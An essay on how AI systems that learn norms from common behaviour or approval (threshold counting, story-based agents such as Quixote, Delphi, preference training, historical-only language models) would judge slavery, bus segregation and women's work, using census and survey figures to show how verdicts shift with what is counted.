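# Norms learned from common behaviour and the entrenchment of practices later judged wrong

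## How a system can learn norms from what people usually do

Some AI systems learn standards of acceptable conduct from data about what people do, what they write and how they rate one another's behaviour. Engineers use such data because nobody has managed to write down all the rules of ordinary life. But people in the past commonly did and approved of things that later generations judged wrong, such as slavery and legal discrimination, and a system that learned from those people would have learned from those practices too.

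In a slave-holding town, such a system would learn about right and wrong only from what the townspeople do at the market, in court and at home. If enough of them bought people, it would tell a visitor that buying a person is acceptable. That answer would be wrong, and it might also make it easier for people who heard it to go on as before. Whether the answer is wrong and whether it helps the practice continue are separate questions, and evidence on one could leave the other unsettled.

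### Common, approved, permissible

The social psychologist Robert Cialdini distinguished two senses of the word "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do in a given situation. An injunctive norm is what most of them approve or disapprove of. *The Role of Network Structure and Initial Group Norm Distributions* (Kohne, Gallagher et al., 2019) uses recycling as an example. "Everybody should recycle" is an injunctive norm, and the fact that many people do not recycle is a descriptive one. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes a similar distinction between beliefs. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. On Bicchieri's account, a social norm exists when enough people prefer to follow a rule on condition that they hold both expectations about it.

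An act is morally permissible if it is in fact acceptable, whether or not people do it or approve of it. Even someone who doubts that there are moral facts needs some such notion, since without it "the town was wrong about slavery" means only that the town's descendants disagree with their ancestors.

Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, recall that women in the Netherlands normally stayed at home with the children, and that people came to see this arrangement as morally better, not just usual. Today Dutch men and women both often work part-time, and a mother's paid job, once uncommon and disapproved of, is common and accepted. These two changes could have happened at different times. Mothers might have taken jobs out of need while their neighbours still disapproved, or the neighbours might have come to approve before many mothers found work. During such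 a period, a count of working mothers and an opinion poll would have given opposite results. Most people today would say that it was permissible for mothers to take paid jobs throughout.

Mellema and colleagues add that a person can hold a moral norm that nobody they know shares. A system that learns from data has no evidence of such a norm until the person acts on it or writes it down, and that act or text is then one observation among thousands.

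### The threshold rule

A frequency learner is a system that treats an act as acceptable when it is common enough in its data. The simplest one needs two counts and a cut-off. Let n be the number of times the system has observed a situation s, and k the number of those times in which the person did act a. Then:

estimated P(a | s) = k / n

permit a in s if k / n ≥ t

The designer picks the threshold t. Suppose the system in the slave-holding town watches estate sales and sees 20 people arrive with enough money to bid for a person, and 14 of them bid. The estimate is 14/20, or 0.7. With t at 0.5, the system permits the purchase. If nine had bid, the estimate would have been 0.45 and the system would have forbidden it.

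This arithmetic does not include any effect on the person being sold. More data makes the estimate of how common buying is more precise, reducing the standard error from about 0.10 with 20 observations to about 0.01 with 2,000, but it does not show whether buying is permissible. The rule also wrongly forbids some practices because they are rare. For example, the system forbids beekeeping because few people in the town keep bees.

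The verdict depends heavily on the reference class, the set of people and situations over which the system counts. If the system counts all 400 adults in the town, including the enslaved, instead of the 20 with money at the sale, the same 14 purchases give 14/400, or 0.035, and the system forbids buying a person. The designer has to choose between the two classes, since the threshold rule doesn't specify which to use.

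No serious system applies the bare rule to moral questions. Real ones differ from it, and from one another, mainly in what they count.

### Scripts learned from stories

The methods most similar to the threshold rule came from Mark Riedl's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the 2010s. The group wanted to give software knowledge of how ordinary situations unfold, so it paid people to write stories about them. In *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012) collected 30 short stories about going to a fast-food restaurant and 68 about taking a date to the cinema, at roughly 60 cents a story. The workers wrote simple sentences with one activity in each. An algorithm grouped sentences that described the same activity into an "event" and then worked out a script, the order in which people expect the events to happen.

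The ordering step is a frequency count with a threshold. For each pair of events, the algorithm takes the n stories that contain both and counts the k stories in which event A comes before event B. It then computes a confidence score from the binomial distribution:

confidence = [C(n,1) + C(n,2) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i stories out of n. Li and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.7 worked well. If ten stories contain both events and six put A first, the score is 0.83 and A goes before B in the script. If only five do, the score is 0.62 and the algorithm leaves the pair unordered. A pair that turns up together in a single story scores 0.5 and fails, which is how rare events fall out of the script without anyone deciding to remove them.

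Li and colleagues acknowledge that the stories people find interesting usually depart from the norm, and that a method requiring statistical significance has trouble capturing departures. This hardly matters for restaurant scripts, but it matters a good deal for moral learning, because a story about a customer who refuses to sit at a segregated counter is a statistical outlier. *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, 2012) introduced the group's story-generating system, Scheherazade, which used a graph of this kind to define the "legal space" of a narrative. "Legal" here means only compatible with the stories people had supplied.

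A script describes what people expect but does not make a machine follow it. Quixote, the group's next system, trained an agent to follow scripts through reinforcement learning, in which the agent repeatedly tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) gave the agent a reward of 2, scaled by how well the action matched the story event, for an action that moved it along one of the learned plots, and −1 for every other action.

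Georgia Tech's announcement of Quixote, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), explains the system's purpose with the example of a robot that has to collect a prescription as fast as possible. The quickest way is to rob the pharmacy, but with rewards drawn from stories, the robot waits in line and pays. Riedl did not claim that the machine had learned a moral rule. According to remarks in a link post about the Quixote paper, Quixote had not learned "do not steal"; it "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating the stories it was given.

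The experiment in Harrison and Riedl's paper illustrates the same point by accident. It used 60 crowdsourced stories about how a bank robbery goes. An agent rewarded only when the robber left with the money had him walk in, empty the till and leave without dealing with anybody, which happened in none of the stories. With the story-based reward, and with the researchers matching story events to actions by hand, the agent carried out a robbery that followed one of the plots. This was a success by Harrison and Riedl's criterion, which was consistency with the stories. The agent learned to rob a bank in the conventional way through the same mechanism that produces a polite customer at the pharmacy.

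Quixote therefore counts conduct as people narrate it, which differs somewhat from conduct as it occurs. In Science Friday's radio interview *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl said that such a system picks up "the most common values that it sees", but also that people who tell even a simple story to a computer tend to tell it what should happen. Their characters stand in line and do not steal. This tilts the data towards the injunctive norm, which is an improvement on watching behaviour. It would have made little difference in the slave-holding town, though, because storytellers tidy up conduct according to their own standards. A slaveholder's account of a well-run auction would have included orderly bidding and prompt payment.

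Riedl and Harrison did not see this dependence on the storytellers as a defect. In the abstract of their 2016 workshop paper on Quixote, they propose that a machine could learn "the values tacitly held by the culture from which the stories originate". Riedl later told a workshop, according to the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017), that different cultures would need different agents, which raises the question of who decides what the AI reads. In a later paper from this line of work, *Story Shaping* (2023), an agent rewards itself for encountering objects and places, and performing actions, that appear in a story.

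### Delphi and the counting of judgements

Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, learned from people's stated judgements rather than their conduct. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, assembled 1.7 million judgements by crdworkers on everyday situations. The largest source drew its situations from an advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Workers responded with rules of thumb, for instance that it is rude to run the blender at five in the morning. The researchers then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model to judge any situation a user typed in. On situations it had not seen, Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then the leading general language model.

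"Correct" here means in agreement with the crowdworkers. Delphi estimates how people would judge an act and returns the most likely judgement, whereas the threshold rule estimates how often people do it. Delphi's reference class is the crowdworkers, and Jiang and colleagues accept that its judgements mostly reflect the 21st-century United States.

Jiang and colleagues call their framework "descriptive", but not in Cialdini's sense, because Delphi describes injunctive norms. They mean that it models factual claims about opinion, such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", rather than claims about how to behave, such as "abandoning babies is bad". They had two reasons: machines of the time could not apply abstract principles to messy cases, and scientists should not choose principles for everyone when society has not agreed on them. As a precedent they cite the philosopher John Rawls,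 who in 1951 proposed collecting many people's judgements and extracting the patterns they shared. By 1971 Rawls had concluded that principles of justice must also correct common opinion, and Jiang and colleagues agree. They also point out that a harmful practice can be common, as smoking in enclosed spaces once was, even though people are more likely to call an act wrong when they believe that most others avoid it.

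One experiment tested Delphi on statements that grant the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to many different groups. When the statements described the present, as in "poor people have the right to own property", Delphi disagreed with 1.30% of them overall and with 6.07% of those about socio-economic groups. With "should have the right" instead, the figures fell to 0.19% and 1.21%. Delphi had evidently learned from its training text some of the difference between how things are and how people think they should be, which a system that only counted behaviour could not do. But its "should" answers still come from the views of the people in the data. If it had learned from a town where most people thought enslaved people should have no rights, the change of wording would have made no difference.

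To find their model's moral errors in that experiment, Jiang and colleagues had to use a standard that did not come from the crowd. They chose the Declaration themselves, and they remark in a footnote that it prohibits slavery even though this excludes the opinions of people who support slavery.

Some of Delphi's bad answers don't copy anyone's norm. The model classed "performing genocide" as wrong but accepted it "if it creates jobs", a view no community would hold on reflection. This is a malfunction, whereas the worry about slavery concerns a system that works as designed.

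### What chat models count

General-purpose chat models have taken over the role of Delphi and the story systems, and a person with a moral question today is far more likely to ask a chat model. Chat models are trained on several kinds of data, and how often something occurs in that data affects the training at more than one point.

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. It learns from how often things appear in writing, which is very different from how often people did them. A pamphlet against slavery has the same weight in the data as an auction notice of equal length, although there may have been many more buyers than pamphleteers. The data also overrepresents people who wrote and whose writing survived.

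In a later stage, people or other models compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A common method fits a score r to each answer so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If three raters in four prefer answer A, the fitted gap between the scores is ln 3, about 1.1. The developer then trains the model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The textbook version of this procedure multiplies the odds of giving A over B by e^(gap / penalty weight). With a weight of 0.1, a three-to-one majority among raters becomes odds of about 59,000 to one (3¹⁰) in the model's answers, if the model started with even odds. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the tendency brings back something close to the hard threshold, because a minority view held by a quarter of the raters can almost disappear from the output.

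This stage counts approval by a reference class of raters, who often follow a company's guidelines. Developers also train models on principles they have written, which are not a count of anyone's behaviour. So a current chat model is only partly a frequency learner, and it is hard to tell from outside how large that part is on a given moral question.

### Two claims about frequency learners

The endorsement claim is that a frequency learner would have approved a past practice now judged wrong. Because the claim is about what a system would output given some data, a historian could in principle check it with a threshold, a reference class and the town's records.

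The freezing claim is that using a frequency learner delays or prevents the correction of such practices. It is a claim about how events in the town would differ with and without the system. The persistence of slavery is not enough to show this, because the town's people were already copying one another before the system arrived.

The endorsement claim can be true while the freezing claim is false. A system that answers "yes" changes nothing if nobody consults it. Jiang and colleagues make a related point when they compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported majority moral opinion in many countries since 1981 without aiming to fix it in place. Critics of Delphi, including Zeerak Talat and colleagues, doubt that a machine that answers moral questions can stay so neutral. Even a system that everyone consults need not stop change if its makers keep its data current. In the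 estate sale example, its verdict flips once the bidders drop from 14 in 20 to nine in 20. The system might freeze the practice if its verdicts keep the number at 14 when it would otherwise have fallen, or if its makers never update the data.

A society's norms can change even when everyone learns them from what is common. Kohne and colleagues simulated networks of 2,000 agents, each of which switches to a different norm when the share of its neighbours who display that norm passes a personal threshold. Norms in the simulated groups still changed, most readily when they were closely tied to group membership. These changes are not necessarily moral progress, however, because the agents move towards whatever their neighbours display.

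The freezing claim can also hold when the endorsement claim fails. If the reference class is all 400 adults in the town, the system forbids buying a person, because only 14 of them do it. If only three speak publicly against slavery, the system forbids that too, for the same reason. The townspeople might ignore the ban on buying people because obeying it would cost them money, but still obey the ban on speaking out because it costs them nothing. The system would then have helped to preserve a practice that it never approved.

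## What a count of behaviour would have said about slavery and segregation

The slave-holding town is fictional, but the 1860 census has enough figures to apply the threshold rule to the real United States. Slaveholders were a minority in every state. A learner that permits only what at least half of people do would therefore have forbidden owning slaves, but it would have permitted most of the other things people did that kept slavery going.

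### Who owned slaves in 1860

The slaveholder counts first appeared in a volume on agriculture. The Census Bureau's *1860 Census* page lists its contents as acreage, machinery, livestock, crops, and the number of slaveholders and slaves. Weber State University's *Statistics on Slavery* reprints the total of 393,967 slaveholders, all of them in the fifteen slave states. The *1860 United States census* put the population of the whole country at 31,443,321, which gives:

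slaveholders / whole population = 393,967 / 31,443,321 = 1.3%

Most of those 31 million people lived where owning slaves was illegal, and almost four million more were slaves themselves. The slave states had 8,036,700 white residents and 253,082 free residents who were not white. Counting only them gives:

slaveholders / free people in slave states = 393,967 / 8,289,782 = 4.8%

This still counts a slaveholder's wife and children as living without slaves. Snopes' *Did Only 1.4 Percent of White Americans Own Slaves in 1860?* (2019) reports the historian Adam Rothman's view that the share of slaveholding families is the better measure. *Slavery*, by Engerman, Sutch and Wright, puts that share at 25% for the South in 1860. For white families alone, Weber State University's *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* gives 36.7% in the Lower South and 25.3% in the Middle South. By state,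 the share of families ranged from 3% in Delaware to 49% in Mississippi.

Counting families instead of people makes slaveholding look about five times as common. The average free family in 1860 had about 5.3 members, so if every slaveholder came from a different family, the 4.8% of people who held slaves belonged to about 25% of families.

People have exploited this freedom. Snopes traces the "1.4%" in its title to a 2005 *Vice* article and later memes, which divide the number of slaveholders by the free population of the whole country to play down white Americans' part in slavery. Writers in *Slate* instead counted slaveholding families in the slave states, and pointed out that they were about as common there as college graduates are in America today.

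The number of slaveholders is uncertain too. *An Analysis of Slaveholders According to the 1850 Census* (Chiswick and Robinson, 2025) points out that enumerators were told to list as "owner" the person whose family or plantation employed the slave. That person might only have been renting, since about 7.5% of the enslaved workforce was on hire at any moment. Colleges, churches, companies and state governments also owned people. The 1850 lists put 90% of enslaved people under the names of free men, yet white women were buyers or sellers in more than 30% of the slave sales in New Orleans. Correcting for all this would change which individuals count as slaveholders, but it would probably not raise the share of families from a quarter to a half, because many of the women belonged to families already counted and many renters are already listed as owners.

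A threshold of 0.5 therefore forbids slaveholding in every state, though by only a percentage point in Mississippi. A threshold of 0.25 permits it in ten of the fifteen slave states. A designer would have good reason to set the threshold even lower, because 0.5 also forbids practising medicine and preaching. Doctors and clergymen made up far less than 4.8% of the free population. Any threshold low enough to permit their work would also permit slaveholding when applied to the same class of people.

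The trend in slaveholding is no better a guide than its level. Engerman and colleagues report that slaveowning families fell from 36% of Southern families in 1830 to 25% in 1860. A learner with a threshold of 0.3 would have switched from permitting slaveholding to forbidding it during those years, while the enslaved population doubled from just under two million to almost four million. The share of slaveholding families fell because the white population grew even faster.

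Not owning slaves is also different from refusing to own them. A healthy young man sold for about $1,500 in New Orleans on the eve of the war, and Chiswick and Robinson found that slaveholding varied with occupation partly because some occupations were richer. The 75% of Southern families without slaves include some who thought slavery was wrong and many who could not afford to buy slaves. It would be more useful for the learner to know how many families had the money and chose not to buy, as at the estate sale, which the census totals do not show.

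### Keeping slaves, buying cotton and looking away

Suppose the learner watches what slaveholders did with the people they held. According to Engerman and colleagues, the 1860 census recorded 3,018 people whose owners had freed them, out of nearly four million. Slaveholders thus kept people enslaved in more than 99.9% of cases, so the learner permits it. The law partly explains that figure. Within five years of Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831, nearly all the Southern states had prohibited owners from freeing anyone without the approval of a legislature or court, and by the 1850s Texas, Mississippi and Georgia had banned freeing people altogether. The count does not distinguish owners who wanted to free people but could not from owners who never considered it.

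The learner could instead count what normally happened to Southerners who weren't white. Of the 4,203,593 in the slave states, 3,950,511, or 94%, were enslaved, according to the same census that produced the 1.3% figure for owning slaves. The writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, whom Snopes quotes, objected to thinking of slavery in the South "as simply something people did", because slavery defined everyone's position, including that of white people who owned nobody. Counting individual acts of ownership misses most of what Coates describes.

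Far more people bought cotton than owned slaves. Minnesota State's *Jacksonian Democracy* reports that 1.8 million of the 3.2 million enslaved people in 1850 produced cotton, and that American cotton made up two-thirds of the world's supply. Nobody counted the buyers, but a rough estimate is possible if all American cotton is treated as slave-grown. This overstates the share a little, because farms without slaves grew some of it. On that assumption, a shopper anywhere in the world who bought three cotton garments, each from a random source, had a (1/3)³, or about 4%, chance of avoiding slave-grown cotton. A learner that counts purchases would permit buying slave-grown cotton, because about 96% of such shoppers would have bought some.

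The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens of free states to help capture escaped slaves. Dickinson College's *After 1850* notes that historians have never properly established how many cases there were, how they ended or how often people resisted, so the share of people who turned in a fugitive they met is unknown. Even if as many as 100,000 free Americans had at some time hidden a fugitive or obstructed a slave catcher, they would have been 0.4% of the free population. The learner would conclude that hiding fugitives was forbidden because it was rare, and that leaving them to the marshals was permitted because nearly everybody did so.

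A Northern merchant who followed all this advice would own no slaves, but he would trade in cotton and turn away anyone fleeing slavery in Georgia. The learner can endorse the conduct that slaveholders needed from everyone else without endorsing slaveholding itself.

The verdict based on buying cotton is more damning than the one based on not interfering, because buying cotton was an act that paid for slavery. A learner that counts non-interference will find it overwhelmingly common whatever the practice, so the high figure for not interfering with slavery is poor evidence that people approved of it.

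### The conduct of enslaved people, and what silence means

The learner's data leave out the people who suffered most, but adding a count of how many enslaved people stayed and how many escaped would make its verdict worse. Because almost all of them stayed, a frequency learner would conclude that remaining in slavery was the accepted thing to do. The census recorded 1,011 escapes in 1850 and 803 in 1860. The later figure is one escape for roughly every 4,900 enslaved people, so 99.98% stayed where they were that year. The 1898 history *Underground Railroad* calls the census figures inadequate, since losses on that scale could hardly explain why the border states pressed for a harsher fugitive law, or why Southern states gave runaways as a reason for secession. But even if the true number was fifty times higher, about 99% stayed.

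Engerman and colleagues read the small number of recorded escapes as a sign that slavery was not crumbling in 1860. They also note that during the war, plantation discipline proved very insecure wherever fighting came near, and that slavery collapsed over broad areas as the Union army advanced. A nearby army would have made little difference if people had stayed on the plantations because they approved of slavery. They had stayed because leaving was too dangerous, and the army's approach reduced that danger.

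Counting what enslaved people wanted would have changed the result. They were 57% of the population of South Carolina and 55% of the population of Mississippi, according to Weber State University. If all of them objected to their enslavement, a poll of every resident would have found a majority against slavery in both states, even if every free person defended it. In the South as a whole they were 32%, so a majority against slavery would have required objections from only about 26% of free people. No one ran such a poll, and in 1850 census enumerators listed enslaved people on a separate schedule under a holder's name, omitting occupation, marital status and literacy, details they recorded for free people.

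In the states where enslaved people made up the largest share of the population, a count of everyone's opinion would show the clearest opposition to slavery, but a count of slaveholding families would come closest to making it look acceptable. The result depends on who is counted, and that is already a moral choice, because leaving out the enslaved assumes that their objections have no bearing on whether slavery is acceptable.

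Learning only from people of good moral reputation does not solve the problem either. Engerman and colleagues record that in 1776 the Society of Friends in England and Pennsylvania required its members to free their slaves or face expulsion. A learner that observed only Quakers who obeyed would have learned a norm against slaveholding more than eighty years before the Civil War. But Chiswick and Robinson found clergymen among the slaveholders of 1850, so a learner that observed Southern ministers might have learned that slaveholding was acceptable. Choosing the Quakers over the ministers because the Quakers were right about slavery assumes the conclusion that the data were supposed to provide.

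Most people, meanwhile, leave no record of an opinion. Take a Northern town of 1,000 adults in which 40 people publicly defend slavery, 60 publicly attack it and 900 keep quiet. The designer can treat the quiet ones in three ways:

silence counts as acceptance: (40 + 900) / 1,000 = 94%

silence is ignored: 40 / (40 + 60) = 40%

silence counts as objection: 40 / 1,000 = 4%

With a threshold of one half, the town counts as accepting slavery under the top rule and rejecting it under the others. The data give no reason to prefer one rule, since people may be silent because they agree, are indifferent, are afraid or have never thought about the question.

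### The Montgomery buses

Segregated seating is a clearer case than slavery because nearly everybody who could follow the rule did. A learner that counted behaviour would have taken segregated seating as the norm, whichever group of people it used as the denominator. Black passengers on the city buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s had to sit at the back and could be told to stand so that white passengers could sit. Those who refused risked arrest. The King Institute's *Montgomery Bus Boycott* names three people arrested in 1955: Claudette Colvin, who was 15, Mary Louise Smith, who was 18, and Rosa Parks.

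Suppose a learner watched Montgomery's buses and recorded whether each passenger followed the seating rule. *Rebellion in Montgomery* puts Black riders at 70% of the bus company's customers, so if 1,000 people rode each day, 700 would be Black. Over 300 days they would take 210,000 rides. If they refused to follow the rule three times, the learner would find that Black passengers complied more than 99.99% of the time, and it would record segregated seating as the city's custom.

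Enforcement makes this figure very weak evidence of what passengers accepted. Suppose that everyone who accepts the rule obeys it, and that the threat of arrest makes 99% of those who hate it obey too. Seeing a passenger obey then multiplies the odds that the passenger accepts the rule by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Seeing a passenger refuse shows that the passenger does not accept it. The three refusals are therefore far more informative than any three of the other rides, but a frequency learner gives every ride the same weight. Marriage records have a similar problem, because they show few interracial couples where the law banned interracial marriage.

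There was plenty of evidence of opposition off the buses. Southern Changes' *The Origins of the Montgomery Bus Boycott* describes the campaigns of the railway porter E. D. Nixon, who won 42% of the vote in a 1954 race for a seat on the county Democratic committee. That spring Jo Ann Robinson of the Women's Political Council, a group of Black professionals, warned the mayor that more than two dozen organisations were talking of a boycott, but neither his campaigns nor her warning changed where people sat.

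After Parks's arrest, Robinson called for a one-day protest in leaflets that read, "Don't ride the buses to work, to town, to school, or anywhere." According to the King Institute, 90% of the city's Black residents stayed off the buses on 5 December 1955.

The learner on the bus would have observed no defiance of the seating rule during the boycott. If turnout for the boycott is the same among regular riders, 70 Black passengers board that day instead of 700, along with the usual 300 white passengers. All 70 sit where the rule puts them, so measured compliance is 100%. The smaller sample should make the learner's estimate less certain, but the estimate does not fall. White passengers go from 30% of the total to 81% (300 of 370), so if the learner weighs the views of passengers as a whole, the boycott increases the weight given to white riders' views.

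This happens because the threshold rule counts only people in the situation, here people on a bus. Someone who refuses by leaving the situation drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. The boycotters could have appeared as counterexamples only if the designer had listed "stay off the bus" among the possible responses. With that option listed, 630 of 700 regular Black riders, or 90%, count as refusing, and the verdict reverses overnight. The learner would still need to know why they were absent, because a bus log looks much the same during a boycott as when people have found a cheaper way to travel. The leaflet gives the reason, which is an advantage for systems that learn from text, if such leaflets survive and are not outnumbered.

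The city also tried to close off alternatives to the buses. It penalised Black taxi drivers who helped the boycotters, obtained injunctions, and indicted more than 80 leaders under a 1921 law against conspiracies to obstruct business. A court convicted Martin Luther King Jr., who led the protest, and ordered him to pay $500 or serve 386 days in jail. If these measures had worked, the passengers would have returned to the back of the bus, and the learner would have counted each ride as another instance of the custom. Instead, the protest lasted 13 months, until the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated buses took effect.

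A record of public demands would have been misleading in a different way. In the list they issued on 8 December 1955, the boycott's organisers asked for courteous drivers, Black drivers on mainly Black routes, and first-come, first-served seating in which Black passengers still filled the bus from the rear and white passengers from the front. The list is better evidence of what Black leaders thought they could get from the city that week than of whether they accepted separate seating.

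### What people think and what they think others think

A designer who distrusts behaviour could collect opinions instead, as Delphi's makers did, but people also adjust the opinions they state to suit their company. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when social pressure leads someone to state a preference in public that differs from the one they hold in private. If enough people do this, each of them may mistake the false consensus they hear for a real one. The result is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold one view but believe that most others hold the opposite view. Pluralistic ignorance can also arise without any lying, if people never discuss the subject.

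Some early examples of people misjudging the norm come from research on race relations. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) recall that Katz and Allport surveyed white fraternity members in 1931 about admitting Black students, and treat the study as a case of people conforming to an opinion they wrongly took to be the norm. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found the same kind of error nationwide in 1968, when most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. Only a minority favoured strict segregation, and people often overestimated that minority's size by a factor of two or more. Segregationists overestimated how many people agreed with them, while tolerant whites underestimated how many shared their view.

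Overestimating support for a practice by a factor of two can change whether a learner permits it. Suppose a quarter of white residents favour segregation but everyone believes that half do. With a threshold of 0.5, a system trained on private answers would forbid segregation, while one trained on statements such as "most people round here want it this way", which are common in text, would permit it. Isenberg and Brauer add that news coverage can contribute to the error, because frequent reports of discrimination and few reports of support for diversity lead readers to think that such support is rare.

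O'Gorman's result depends on whites having told interviewers the truth about their own views, and some may not have. Berinsky used national election surveys to show that polls overstate support for school integration because some opponents hide their opposition. His statistical methods also predicted New York's racially charged 1989 mayoral election better than the raw polls did. If white respondents in 1968 hid their opposition too, some of the gap between their stated views and their guesses about their neighbours' views reflected segregationist views they hid from interviewers. Preference falsification can therefore bias a learner in either direction, since people hide tolerance or prejudice depending on which is respectable around them.

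*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) deals with this problem more thoroughly, using evidence from Saudi Arabia. The researchers asked 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men answered anonymously, in sessions of about 30 people from the same area, and 87% agreed. Each man then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. About three-quarters guessed too low. In a national online survey of roughly 1,500 men, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated the number who did.

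To check for polite lying, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some of the national sample a list of policy positions and asked only how many they supported. Others received the same list plus an item on women's work. Nobody had to reveal a view on any single item. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who support the extra item, so averages of 2.0 and 2.8 would mean that 80% support it. The actual result was also 80%, close to the 82% who had agreed when asked directly, so the support appears to have been real. However, underestimating that support is a smaller error than believing oneself in the minority. A man who guessed 70% when the truth was 87% is counted as wrong, although he correctly guessed that most people were in favour.

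Only 4% of the men in the national survey had a wife who worked outside the home. A norm learned by counting conduct would have forbidden wives to work outside the home, while one learned by counting private approval would have permitted it by a wide margin. As with slavery, it matters which act is counted, because 43% of the wives had a job of some kind and most of those women worked from home.

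Bursztyn and colleagues also tested whether the mistaken beliefs discouraged men from helping their wives find work. They told half the Riyadh men how many in their session had agreed, then offered all of them a choice between a gift card and signing up their wives for a job-matching service. Among the men who weren't told, 23% chose the service, and the information raised that share by nine percentage points. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others, although the study was too small to detect a change in employment. The number of working wives was therefore low partly because men misjudged their neighbours' views, and a learner that took that number as the norm would have adopted the same error.

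*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* put the Riyadh questions to male and female students at King Saud University and largely reproduced the underestimate of support. The pattern of misperception was markedly different on the question of how women's work affects the family, so a designer cannot correct for pluralistic ignorance by adding a fixed amount to every reported norm.

### Counts and verdicts

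With a threshold of one half, the counts give these verdicts:

| What the learner counts | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Slaveholders among all Americans, 1860 | 1.3% | Forbids owning slaves |
| Slaveholders among free people in slave states | 4.8% | Forbids owning slaves |
| Slaveholding families in the South | 25% | Forbids owning slaves |
| Slaveholding families in Mississippi | 49% | Forbids owning slaves, by one point |
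| Enslaved people whose owners did not free them | over 99.9% | Permits keeping slaves |
| Shoppers with some slave-grown cotton among three garments (rough estimate) | 96% | Permits buying it |
| Free Americans who helped fugitives (assumed upper figure) | 0.4% | Forbids helping them |
| Enslaved people who did not escape, 1860 | 99.98% | Treats staying as the norm |
| South Carolinians opposed to slavery, if all enslaved people objected | at least 57% | Forbids slavery |
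| Black bus passengers who obeyed the seating rule, before and during the boycott (illustration) | almost 100% | Permits segregated seating |
| Regular Black riders who stayed off the bus on 5 December 1955 (illustration) | 90% | Forbids segregated seating |
| Young married Saudi men whose wives worked outside the home | 4% | Forbids such work |
| Young married Saudi men who approved of such work | 82% | Permits it |

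## What language models trained only on old text say

The census figures stand in for a learner that nobody in 1860 could have built. Researchers can now get closer to that learner by training a language model only on old text and asking it for moral verdicts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these historical language models "vintage" in *Introducing talkie*, borrowing the term from Owain Evans. The models are the nearest thing to a direct test of the endorsement claim. Counting slaveholders requires first choosing an act and a population, whereas a historical language model has learned from whatever its makers could find in print and will complete almost any sentence that calls for a moral judgement.

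The results so far support the endorsement claim for some attitudes, such as disapproval of interracial marriage. They provide much less evidence about slavery, because the training text for the largest models continues for decades after abolition.

### Keeping modern text out

Telling a modern chat model to answer as if the year were 1913 would be cheaper than training a model only on old text, but Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that this fails because a prompt cannot remove what a model learned in training. However the user words the request, later events still affect the answer, much as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot un-know the Second World War. The problem may be worse on moral questions, because a modern model told to speak as a slaveholder has learned that role partly from later writers who condemned slaveholders.

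Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, removes only part of the problem. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of old prose did not make it write in the style of the period. Their fine-tuned models fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell the output from real historical text. The BookPAGE project fine-tuned models on fiction one decade at a time, and ProgressGym's models do something similar by century. Such models can show how answers change with the training text, such as which religions a model associates with defacing a monument. But they are weak evidence of what a machine of the period would have said, because the underlying model had already learned from modern text. The developer of TimeCapsuleLLM, who posts as haykgrigo3, gives this reason for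 training from scratch, saying that what an existing model has already learned "won't go away" with fine-tuning.

Training a model from scratch requires a large amount of reliably dated text, and library catalogues do not supply reliable dates. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918, then searched them for signs of later writing such as "gestapo", ISBNs and phrases containing later years. Some apparent leaks were genuine period text, such as a loan issued in 1908 that ran until 1968 and a comic story from 1905 set in 1953. An encyclopedia's reference to 1989 was a scanning error for 1289. Kocur removed 2.47% of the collection and estimates that between 0.04% (more than a million words) and 0.38% of the remaining text is later writing, including modern translations of old books.

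Kocur then checked whether the cutoff had worked by measuring the probability the largest model assigned to terms from before and after 1918. The geometric mean probability per byte (roughly one letter) was about 0.54 for the earlier terms and 0.06 for the later ones. For Bielik, a modern Polish model, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.38 and 0.42. When Kocur gave the historical model the start of a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it supplied the year 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

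These checks catch modern facts more easily than modern opinions. This matters most in the last stage of building a chat model, when developers train it on pairs of questions and answers so that it replies to users instead of continuing their text. If people today write the pairs, the model can learn their views along with the format. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) addressed this by restricting every training answer for their model, TypewriterLM, to vocabulary from historical documents. That excludes "television" but would not exclude "people of different races may marry", since a reader in 1913 knew all of those words.

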